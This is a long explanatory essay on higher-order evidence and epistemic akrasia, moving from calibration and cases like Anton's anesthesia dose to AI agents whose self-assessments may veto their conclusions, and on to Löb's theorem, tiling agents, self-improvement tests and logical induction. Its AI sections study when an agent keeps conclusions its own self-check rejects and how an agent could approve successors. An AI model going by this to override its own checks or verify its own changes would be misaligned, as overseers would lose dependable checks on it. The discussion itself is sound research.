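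A different problem arises when the person has other relevant information. Suppose the two friends who got different answers for the restaurant bill are each 90% confident of their own, and each is right 80% of the time at that level. By step 2, each answer has an objective probability of 0.8, which is impossible because they can't both be right. Roush accepts that this description is contradictory, and concludes that we need more information to determine what the friends should rationally believe. But reliable people sometimes disagree, and they can do so without contradiction. The contradiction arises here because each 80% figure is based on only one friend's confidence. Similarly, the witness's 70% would no longer be the right figure if she learned that John had a solid alibi. Roush's later derivation doesn't need step 2, but it also applies only when the person has no further information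 of this kind.

After moving to 0.7, the witness might apply the rule again by asking how reliable she is at 0.7, and keep revising without ever settling on an answer. Roush replies that the relevant record now consists of cases in which she started at 0.9 and corrected herself to 0.7. Each further correction needs a narrower record, and she will soon run out of data. Running out of data is a good reason to stop, but the first correction also depends on the choice of record, just as Nadia's calibration depended on how we grouped her forecasts. Roush advises using the most specific group of cases that the witness has data for and reason to think relevant.

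Teddy Seidenfeld argues that calibration is a poor goal because a forecaster can achieve it by forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every day. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, also point out that a forecaster can always get an excellent calibration score without any expertise. Roush answers that her rule corrects each credence from its starting value and doesn't aim at a good overall score. A witness who was more confident about one suspect than another can therefore keep that distinction after correcting both credences. Foster and Hart also give a procedure for recalibrating any forecaster's predictions without losing the expertise in them.

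The 70% figure may not show that the witness reasoned badly. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated. The witness may have responded properly to what she saw, and the research on witnesses may simply be new evidence. Roush's rule works either way, because it uses only how often people like her are right. But this means she can follow the rule without judging whether her original confidence fitted her evidence.

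## When a judgment and the verdict on it conflict, which should give way?

Suppose the pilot reads the altimeter and concludes that she isn't justified in believing she has enough fuel, but keeps believing it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for weakness of will. An epistemically akratic person believes something while believing that she isn't justified in believing it.

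Many philosophers think this combination is always irrational. But a ban on it is wide-scope, so the pilot could comply by giving up either her belief about the fuel or her verdict on that belief. On *defeat views*, the warning removes her justification for the belief, so she should give it up. On the *right-reason view*, she should give up the verdict if it is mistaken. On *level-splitting views*, she may keep both. If her calculation was bad, all three views imply that she shouldn't believe she has enough fuel. They differ on cases like Amelia's, in which the calculation is perfect and the warning is misleading.

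### Giving up the belief

Richard Feldman considers the belief "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that". Both halves could be true, but if the second is true, it isn't reasonable to believe the first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt presents his argument, the belief can't be both true and reasonable, and a pilot who noticed that she held it would know this.

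Sophie Horowitz asks how an akratic pilot could explain her own success. The pilot thinks that her conclusion about the fuel is true but that her evidence doesn't support it, so she has to believe she got lucky. She might even have to be grateful for her hypoxia, if the lack of oxygen made her ignore the altimeter and a clear-headed pilot would have wrongly concluded that the tank was too empty.

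Akrasia looks even worse when the person has to act. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe Anton, an anesthesiologist who has to choose between dose A and dose B for a patient. He works through complex medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. Then Sam, the hospital chef, confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food as a prank, and says that doctors in this state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary, but Anton has no reason to doubt Sam. If he stays highly confident that B is right, he should think that giving B is the right thing to do, and give it. He could do this cheerfully, on the grounds that B is right and it doesn't matter whether he is rational, or he could do it while feeling guilty about his confidence, but neither seems a sensible way to treat a patient.

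On a defeat view, Anton should become much less confident of B, even though he reasoned well. This is unfortunate, but misleading evidence of any kind can make someone lose a true belief. If a reliable nurse had misread the patient's weight, Anton might also have had to give up the right answer.

A more troubling objection is that a rule of yielding to doubt seems to undermine itself. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, explains the problem with two philosophers. Connie believes that people should become much less confident when someone equally capable disagrees with them. Steadman, whom she considers her equal, believes that they should stick to their own assessment of the evidence. Suppose that Connie starts out certain of her rule. By that rule, she should meet Steadman halfway and move to a credence of 0.5. But now she is only half convinced that she should have moved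 at all. If she weights each rule's recommendation by her credence in the rule, she should go back up to 0.75, then down to 0.625, and so on. The philosopher Matt Weiner noticed that these adjustments settle down at the value of c for which

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1,

which is 2/3. Christensen finds this answer odd even though it is stable. The more weight Connie gives to her own rule, the less confident of it she has to be.

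Adam Elga argues that the problem is more fundamental, because any method that sometimes recommends switching to a rival is inconsistent. Connie's rule requires her to compromise with other philosophers on some further question, but it also requires her to lose confidence in the rule, and so to compromise less than it requires. Elga's solution is to exempt the rule from itself, so that Connie should be conciliatory about everything except whether to be conciliatory. The exemption looks like special pleading, although the main defender of the right-reason view thinks that every rule of rationality needs one.

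### Giving up the verdict

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum agrees with Feldman and Horowitz that akrasia is always irrational, but he uses this premise to argue that some verdicts can't be rational. Suppose Anton's situation requires him to believe that B is the right dose, but also permits the verdict that this belief is irrational. Then some rationally flawless set of attitudes would include that verdict. If the set leaves out the belief about B, it lacks something his situation requires. If it includes that belief, it is akratic. The set is flawed either way, so no situation can both require a belief and permit the verdict that the belief is irrational.

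Titelbaum then defends a more general claim, that mistakes about what rationality requires are always irrational. He restricts it to mistakes that a person could in principle correct just by thinking, so it doesn't cover someone who has misread a gauge or forgotten what she used to believe. He concludes that when two equally capable people disagree about the same evidence, the one who assessed it correctly should keep her conclusion. If \$43 was the right share of the restaurant bill, the friend who got that answer should keep it.

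This seems to ignore how persuasive misleading testimony can be. Titelbaum replies that a rule allowing testimony to justify anything would defeat itself. Suppose that rationality required people to believe whatever others told them, and that someone told Anton, "It is irrational to believe anything on the basis of testimony." He would have to believe this, but since he learned it from testimony, he would also have to think it irrational to believe it, which would make him akratic.

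We could try to save the rule by adding an exception for testimony that contradicts it. Titelbaum shows that this isn't enough, because several rules together can cause the same problem. Suppose a woman can see her hands, and someone tells her that either it is irrational to believe testimony or she has no hands. This doesn't contradict the testimony rule, so she should believe it, and she should also believe that she has hands, because she can see them. If she should believe what follows from her beliefs, she must conclude that it is irrational to believe testimony, and she is akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that every such rule needs a broader exception for any falsehood about what rationality requires. He thinks the most obvious explanation is that people can work out such requirements by reflection, and that this always gives them more justification than testimony could take away.

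The short proof doesn't settle Anton's case by itself. A defender of the defeat view can accept every step and still say that after Sam's confession, Anton's situation no longer requires him to believe that B is right. To rule this out, Titelbaum needs the further claim that testimony can't outweigh what reflection could show Anton about his medical evidence. This claim is hard to accept when the testimony is about how well Anton can reflect. And even if Anton can't rationally believe a falsehood about what his evidence supports, it doesn't follow that he can't rationally be unsure what it supports.

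Daniel Greco describes a problem for this position in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014). If akrasia is always irrational, nobody can have a justified false belief about what she ought to believe. But people seem able to have justified false beliefs about every other subject, and it is hard to see why this one should be different.

### Keeping both

Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates accept that such beliefs are possible. They argue that a norm still applies to someone who has evidence that she has breached it. Anton's medical evidence about the patient still supports dose B, and Sam's confession supports the verdict that Anton may well have reasoned badly. If each belief has good evidence about its own subject, it isn't obvious why Anton should give up either.

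Weatherson's best-known example comes from ethics. Frances correctly believes that she should lie to prevent a murder. Then she goes to university, where brilliant Kantian professors give her excellent reasons to think that lying is always wrong. One evening a man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie, and that she should also believe that lying would be wrong. Titelbaum objects that the professors' expertise is as much a reason to follow their advice as to believe it. If rationality still requires Frances to lie, whatever makes this so is also a reason to doubt the professors. Many people will agree with Weatherson that Frances should lie, but they may be thinking about what is right rather than what is rational for someone with her evidence.

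Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends level-splitting differently, by arguing that the alternative may be impossible to state. A general rule for yielding to self-doubt has to guide people in responding rationally to evidence that they haven't responded rationally, and she argues that such rules run into paradoxes. Her paper *Enkrasia or evidentialism?: Learning to love mismatch* traces the whole dispute to a clash between two attractive ideas: that people should believe what their evidence supports, and that their beliefs should match their views about what it is rational to believe.

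The main objection to keeping both is that it allows *bootstrapping*, which means using a method's own results to show that the method is reliable. Suppose Anton works out the doses for ten patients after talking to Sam, and gets them all right. On a level-splitting view, he can be highly confident of each dose because his medical evidence supports it, so he can conclude that he got nearly all of them right. But he expected to be right only 60% of the time, and at that rate the chance of getting all ten right is about 0.6%. He therefore seems entitled to infer that the mushrooms never affected him, even though his only check on the doses was the reasoning that Sam told him to distrust.

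Level-splitters could respond with a separate rule against testing a method using only its own results. Other theories probably need such a rule too, since someone with no information about her reliability could try the same thing. But the rule would leave Anton highly confident of each of ten answers yet unwilling to conclude that he had done well, which is almost as strange as the combination he started with.

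Some philosophers now doubt that the problem lies in akrasia itself. Christensen, who did much to make the defeat view popular, argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that some akratic beliefs are rational, and that those that are irrational, as most are, aren't irrational because they are akratic. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio present families of counterexamples in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021) and call the case for anti-akratic principles "surprisingly weak". One can reject a universal ban on akrasia and still think that Anton should be less confident of dose B once he learns about the mushrooms.

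Another possibility is that the norms really do conflict. Claire Field argues in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) that universal rational requirements are inconsistent if people can be rationally mistaken about rationality and akrasia is irrational. Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, proposes treating such requirements as defeasible, so that each holds by default but can give way to another, as a promise does when an emergency makes it impossible to keep. This would fit Christensen's view that Amelia does the most rational thing available when she doubts her conclusion but still falls short of an ideal.

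### How much confidence should a warning remove?

If Anton should yield to some extent, he could decide how far by using a simple rule that Roger White has discussed. We trust a thermometer only as much as we think it is reliable, and perhaps we should trust our own conclusions in the same way. Sliwa and Horowitz call this rule *guess calibration*. It says that if a person concludes that p, her credence in p should equal her prior expected reliability about p. The reliability is "prior" because she estimates it without using the reasoning in question, as in Christensen's remedy for the pilot. If she thinks several levels of reliability are possible, she averages them, weighting each by how likely it is. Anton expects to be right 60% of the time, so under this rule his credence in B should be 0.6.

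But suppose his colleague Ana looks at the same medical evidence, reasons badly, and concludes that A is the right dose. She hears the same confession and lowers her credence in A to 0.6. Under guess calibration, Anton and Ana are equally rational. The evidence strongly supports B, but on this view it matters only because it led each of them to a guess.

This consequence is even harder to accept in a case without mushrooms. Suppose someone has never misjudged her evidence and has no reason to think today will be different. Her evidence supports p to degree 0.8, so she expects her guess about p to be right 80% of the time. But this time she makes a mistake, concludes that p is false, and ends up with a credence of 0.8 that it is false. According to guess calibration, she is rational, even though she has misread her evidence.

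Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose *evidential calibration*, which says that if the evidence favors p over its negation, a person's credence in p should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that p. The medical evidence then determines which dose to favor, and the warning still determines how confident to be in it.

| | Dose the evidence favors | Dose guessed | Credence in B under guess calibration | Credence in B under evidential calibration |
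|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | B | B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ana | B | A | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This explains why Ana's final opinion is worse than Anton's. It also prevents bootstrapping. If Anton has a credence of only 0.6 that each of his ten doses is right, he should expect about six of them to be right, which is what he would have predicted from Sam's confession.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Ana has no way to follow the rule. She thinks the evidence favors A, and learning that people in her state are right 60% of the time doesn't show her that she is among the 40% who are wrong. To comply, she would have to see that the evidence favors B, and then she wouldn't have made her mistake. Sliwa and Horowitz offer the rule as a constraint on ideally rational credences, and a standard can be correct even if someone can't tell that she is failing to meet it. But as the entry points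 out, they then need to explain why Ana has to be right about what her medical evidence supports but only has to go by her expected reliability, not her actual reliability.

Under evidential calibration, the strength of the evidence also makes no difference. Anton's credence in B should be 0.6 whether his medical evidence alone supports 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this by pointing to logic and mathematics, where the support for a conclusion is as strong as it could be, but self-doubt should still lower a person's confidence, as it should for the volunteer who drank the drugged coffee.

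Their rule doesn't remove all conflict between a judgment and the verdict on it. Anton knows that the right credence for him is 0.6 in whichever dose his evidence favors. He is 60% confident that it favors B, in which case his credence of 0.6 in B is right. If it favors A instead, his credence in B should be 0.4. So the average of the credences that he thinks might be rational is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

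and yet the rule requires him to stay at 0.6. He has to think that his credence might be too high and can't be too low. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this. They think that such mild mismatches can be rational, and that what we should rule out is high confidence in both "B is right" and "my evidence doesn't support B".

They leave open what Anton should do if the mushrooms might have affected all his reasoning, including his estimate of his own reliability. Like the witness who keeps reapplying Roush's rule, he might never reach a stable answer.

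### Deferring as a policy

Someone who has to decide what to do with her verdicts may not need to settle what rationality requires in each case. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that a person who keeps a belief despite a misleading warning may still be justified in it, but that we can criticize the person's disposition to keep beliefs in such situations. We judge a disposition by how often it leads to true belief or knowledge, compared with the other dispositions the person could have had.

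If most warnings are accurate, a person who heeds them all will lose a few true beliefs, but a person who ignores them all will keep many false ones. Heeding only the accurate warnings would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio says that such dispositions "are not normally humanly feasible". Her example is climbers who double-check their equipment. To do so only when they had made a mistake, they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they hadn't noticed.

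So an agent that can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones does best to defer to its verdicts. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers this the strongest defense of deferring, because it works even if the level-splitters are right about justification, but argues that it can fail for some artificial agents.

In his example, an AI agent examines the source code of a software library and correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find any particular error. This time the warning is misleading. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent goes on believing its conclusion. A designer could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws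 any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

### A signal that the self-assessment can't use

Lasonen-Aarnio's argument assumes that an agent can use whatever sensitivity it has to its errors when it assesses itself. Agolli describes what he calls a *dissociated* agent, for which this is false. When someone challenges one of its conclusions, whether it keeps the conclusion depends on an internal signal that is usually present when the reasoning was sound and usually absent when it wasn't. The agent's self-assessment can't draw on this signal or on any record of how well it has worked.

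He then compares policies for 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. A conclusion is well-founded if the reasoning behind it was sound, and ill-founded otherwise. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. The agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for giving one up.

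An agent that always defers keeps nothing and scores 0, while one that never defers scores 100 − 900 = −800, so without a signal it is better to defer. But suppose the signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 well-founded ones and 45 ill-founded ones, for a score of +50.

Agolli next gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. The self-assessment approves a conclusion when this second cue is favorable and rejects it otherwise. He distributes the cases as follows.

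| Internal signal | Second cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Does the agent keep it? | Does the self-assessment approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favorable | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Unfavorable | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Absent | Favorable | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Absent | Unfavorable | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The self-assessment correctly approves 40 conclusions and correctly rejects 880, so it is right 920 times in 1,000. The agent is akratic about the 101 conclusions in the second row, 57 of which are well-founded. If a veto forces the agent to give up all 101, it keeps only the 39 conclusions in the first row, and its score falls from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

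A self-assessment that is right 92% of the time can be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because those cases aren't a random sample. Most of its successes are in the last row, where it rejects 836 bad conclusions that the agent gives up anyway. Its veto makes a difference only when the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. Since the agent seldom keeps a conclusion unless its reasoning was sound, the self-assessment's mistakes are unusually common among these disagreements. Similarly, a copy editor might be right about nearly every word in a chemistry textbook but wrong about most of the technical terms she wants to change after the author has checked them.

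If the self-assessment could use the signal, it would approve all 140 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, since more than half of those in each of the first two rows are well-founded. It could also learn that conclusions the agent keeps after a warning are usually well-founded. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, as long as someone had checked those conclusions against the facts rather than relying on the agent's own confidence.

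The example shows that obeying a reliable verdict can make an agent worse, but the result depends on the stipulated numbers. Suppose that keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses two points instead of one. Following the signal then scores 95 − 90 = 5, while the veto scores 38 − 2 = 36. The veto becomes the better policy once a bad conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times the points a good one earns. A mistake in Anton's hospital or on the pilot's flight would surely deserve a heavier penalty than that. Agolli states that he assumes equal weights. He also proves, more generally, that relying on the self-assessment alone is safe for every choice of weights only if the signal adds no information to the self-assessment.

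The argument also gives Anton no reason to ignore Sam. Nothing in the story suggests that Anton has a reliable signal of this kind, and without one the case for deferring to Sam still holds.

### Why agreement doesn't show improvement

A designer who gave up the veto might still reward the agent in training whenever its conclusions and verdicts agreed. Agolli argues that this could do as much harm as good. He compares the agent that examined the software library with an auditing agent that sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. When the auditor assesses the conclusion, it correctly reaches a negative verdict, but it keeps the conclusion anyway.

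Both agents are akratic in the same way, but the auditor should give up its conclusion, while the other agent needs a better-informed self-assessment. A veto would correct the auditor but make the other agent give up a sound judgment about the software library. Under the opposite rule, which Agolli calls the *echo*, an agent's self-assessment comes to approve whatever judgments the agent keeps. This would give the right verdict on the software library but also teach the auditor to approve a bad inference. Training for agreement between judgment and self-assessment would reward changing either one.

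Agolli illustrates this with two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded. The self-assessment rejects all 1,000, but the agent keeps 140. In the first group, 95 of those 140 are well-founded, so the agent scores +50, and a veto would reduce this to 0. In the second, only 45 are well-founded, so the agent scores −50, and a veto would raise this to 0. The agent and the self-assessment disagree equally often in both groups, so nobody could tell which group needed the veto without finding out which conclusions were well-founded.

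Agreement between an agent's judgments and its self-assessment can even be a bad sign. If the auditor's self-assessment had overlooked the problem with the identifiers and then improved enough to notice it, the auditor would become more akratic until it revised its conclusions. A self-assessment that always agreed with the agent would be useless as a check, because it would add nothing to what the agent's decisions already showed.

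### Checking before withdrawing

Agolli doesn't conclude that the agent should ignore its verdicts. In his example, the self-assessment approves 39 of the conclusions that the agent keeps and rejects the other 101. Only 1 of the approved conclusions is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the rejected ones, so the rejected ones are much more worth checking. Suppose that the agent has to decide which conclusions to report to other investigators, and that reports score in the same way as conclusions. Suppose also that it can have a conclusion checked for a deduction of 0.2 points, and hold back the report if the reasoning was bad. If it reports all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked, it scores 57 − 44 = 13. If it checks them first, it scores 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2.

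He proposes a principle he calls *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the verdict is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. A designer should let the self-assessment force withdrawal only if there is already evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that the agent already uses should also be able to correct the self-assessment, which should keep some checks of its own. An adverse verdict may be a decisive reason to postpone an irreversible action even when it isn't a sufficient reason to give up a belief.

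This advice is sensible for people too, and it requires less agreement about rationality than the other positions. Before Anton gives the injection, he can ask a colleague who didn't eat the frittata to work out the dose, whether or not he is still entitled to believe that B is right. But the advice doesn't help the pilot if she can't reach anyone on the radio and has to choose a landing strip now. She has to act on some view about the fuel, and if she has no proven way of telling when her doubts are misleading, Lasonen-Aarnio's argument favors deferring to those doubts.

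The principle also doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. If the signal counts as part of the agent's evidence, a defeat theorist can say that the agent's verdict was wrong because it left out some of that evidence. If the signal is only a reliable mechanism whose results the agent doesn't have as evidence, the theorist can still call the agent irrational, but must admit that the agent could become less accurate by obeying its own verdicts.

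One might also doubt that such a system has a belief and a verdict at all. A language model that asserts something in response to one prompt and denies that the claim is justified in response to another may just be producing two outputs. Agolli suggests an experiment that changes the signal and the evaluator's record separately. Changing the signal should affect which conclusions the agent keeps but not its verdicts, and changing the record should affect its verdicts but not which conclusions it keeps when the signal is strong. Both results together would give us some reason to think that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds.

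Nobody has shown that a dissociated agent exists. Agolli cites experiments suggesting that language models contain, and sometimes use, unreported information about their errors. But those experiments measured whether the models' answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. No study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound, or shown that such a signal affects which judgments a model keeps after a credible warning even though the model can't use it to assess itself. A test would need cases that include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, and warnings whose accuracy varied independently of how trustworthy they seemed.

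## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Anton could ignore Sam's confession if he could prove that his own reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. No doctor can prove this, but logicians have answered the question exactly for a simpler agent. This agent's judgments are the theorems of a formal system, which are the sentences that follow from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Its norm is "accept only what is true", which it meets if the system is *sound*, meaning that everything the system proves is true. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 implies that an agent capable of basic arithmetic can't prove that its own system is sound unless the system is inconsistent.

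### How a system can describe its own proofs

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers. It can express claims about proofs even though it has no word for "proof". A proof is a finite string of symbols, and we can code any string as a number, much as a computer stores text. Checking whether a number codes a proof is a calculation, like checking whether a number is prime. So for any sentence P, there is a statement about numbers that is true exactly when a proof of P exists. Logicians write this statement as □P and read it as "P is provable".

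If we call the system T, three facts describe how well it can reason about its own proofs.

- **Fact 1.** If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because it can check the proof by calculation.
- **Fact 2.** T proves □P → □□P, which is Fact 1 stated inside the system.
- **Fact 3.** T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. In other words, T can tell that its proofs can be chained together.

Coding also lets sentences refer to themselves. For any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

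To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P. This requirement is a logical counterpart of the reflection principles for credences, which require a person to trust her own degrees of belief.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a theory T proves □P → P ("if P is provable in T, then P is true"), then T proves P. So T can establish the reliability of its proofs of P only if it can prove P anyway. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about combinations. It therefore can't prove even the seemingly modest claim that if this theorem is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true.

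The proof uses a variant of the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. T proves L → (□L → P), because of how we chose L.
2. By Fact 1, T proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. Using Fact 3 twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
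4. By Fact 2, T proves □L → □□L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves □L → □P.
6. We supposed that T proves □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
7. L is equivalent to □L → P, so T proves L.
8. By Fact 1, T proves □L.
9. From steps 6 and 8, T proves P.

If T proved its own soundness, □P → P, for every sentence P, it would prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and every sentence follows from that. When P is "0 = 1", □P → P just means that T has no proof of 0 = 1, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

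None of this suggests that T is unsound. We can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound by using a stronger system, though that system can't prove its own soundness either. Even if T could prove its own soundness, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including every claim about its own reliability. Similarly, a badly hypoxic pilot could give Amelia's argument that she must be thinking clearly. The theorem causes more trouble when an agent needs to rely on its own soundness to make a decision.

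### Approving a successor

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the trouble using a program that has to answer one of two questions. Someone either offers it chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The programmer wants it to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but every later successor must also take the chocolate. A program is called *good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

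An obvious design, which we can call Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y if and only if it finds a proof in T that Y is good. If T is sound, Bot is good. But suppose someone offers Bot an exact copy of itself. To accept the copy, Bot must prove that the copy accepts only good programs, which means proving, for every program Y:

□(Y is good) → Y is good.

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that Y isn't good. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the line above for this Y only if it can prove that Y is good, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, Bot rejects a copy of itself. Bot would accept a program that takes the chocolate and rejects every successor, because T can prove that such a program is good without relying on any program's proofs.

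Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) raised this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent *tiles* if it is willing to produce successors with the same design, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the *Löbian obstacle* as an agent's inability to trust such successors by proving that their conclusions will be true. An agent faces the same obstacle with its later self. When it decides today whether to act tomorrow on whatever it has proved by then, it is in effect deciding whether to approve a successor that reasons by the same rules.

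The agent generally can't avoid the problem by working out in advance what its successor will do, as Fallenstein and Soares (2015) explain in *Vingean Reflection*. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't predict exactly what a character much smarter than the author would do. If the successor is supposed to be better at reasoning, the agent has to base its approval on general facts, such as how the successor makes decisions and what it is trying to achieve.

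### Partial remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that T₀ is sound, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. But the last agent can't approve any successor that relies on proofs in T₀. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand successors, but each would be able to prove less than the one before, which is a serious drawback for an agent that wants its successors to be better than it is.

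The agent could instead trust only short proofs. For any fixed length, T can prove that if P has a proof no longer than that, then P is true. One way is to list and check every string up to that length, but this makes the new proof far longer than the proofs it covers. Limiting the length doesn't remove the obstacle, since a bounded form of Löb's theorem applies to systems that search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this form, from Critch (2019), to show that some programs can cooperate. Each of two identical programs cooperates if it finds a proof, within the limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, both find the proof and cooperate. The theorem helps here because a proof that the programs will cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas a proof that Y is good doesn't make Y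 take the chocolate.

The chocolate post suggests changing what the program has to prove. A program is *backed* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is backed. A new version of Bot accepts Y if and only if it finds a proof that Y is backed. This version can accept its own copy, because the copy takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is backed.

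This works because the new Bot only has to show that its successors will have proofs, not that those proofs will be correct. We still have to assume that T is sound to conclude that every later program takes the chocolate. The remedy is also brittle, because the new Bot rejects a successor that accepts programs after proving only that there is a proof that they are backed. We might consider that successor nearly as careful, but Bot would have to trust T again to approve it.

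Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test that always finishes can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. This applies even if a designer replaces proofs with another kind of test, such as a set of benchmark tasks or an automated reviewer. Suppose the right output for some task is 1 and the current program outputs 0. We can write a new program that runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects an improvement. The result also holds for tests that use random choices and are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

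A test can still reject every bad update. One that rejects everything does this, as does one that accepts only updates with a proof in a sound system, but both will miss some improvements. We can also find every improvement on a finite list if we run each program for a fixed time and count only what it does in that time. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls.

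### Replacing truth with probability

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so an agent might avoid it by using credences instead, but an agent with credences about its own credences can also run into paradoxes. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". To construct a similar sentence about credences, let G be "my credence in G is below 0.5", and suppose that the agent is coherent and always knows its exact credences. If its credence in G is below 0.5, it knows that G is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.5 or more, it knows that G is false, so its credence should be 0.

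Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, avoid the contradiction by letting the agent know its credences to any degree of precision short of perfect. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, they require that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The agent's credence in G is then exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that this credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 0.5, but it can't tell whether the credence is below 0.5. The proof shows that such coherent credences exist. The research institute MIRI, whose workshop produced the result, announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But the proof doesn't provide a way to compute the credences, so no real agent could have them.

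### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes credences that an agent could compute, at least in principle. Ordinary probability theory requires a coherent person to be certain of every logical truth, even one that would take centuries to work out. The reasoner in the paper instead starts out unsure about mathematics and improves as it thinks. For example, before it can calculate a distant digit of π, it should be about 10% confident that the digit is a 7.

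Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner updates its prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. This requirement is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book against the reasoner, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets it.

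A logical inductor can have credences about its own future credences. On day n, its credence in a sentence is approximately the expected value of its credence in that sentence on a later day m, where m depends on n. Its credences serve as market prices, so if it expected the price of a sentence to rise, a trader could profit by buying shares in that sentence now and selling them later.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this isn't yet trust. Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in φ, and thinks it equally likely that its later credence will be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, as it should be. But the reasoner might also think that φ is true if its later credence is 0.1 and false if it is 0.9. It would then regard its later self as an anti-expert. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, for sentences φₙ that an efficient algorithm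 can list,

Pₙ(φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 80% confident of something, it should be at least about 80% confident of it on that supposition.

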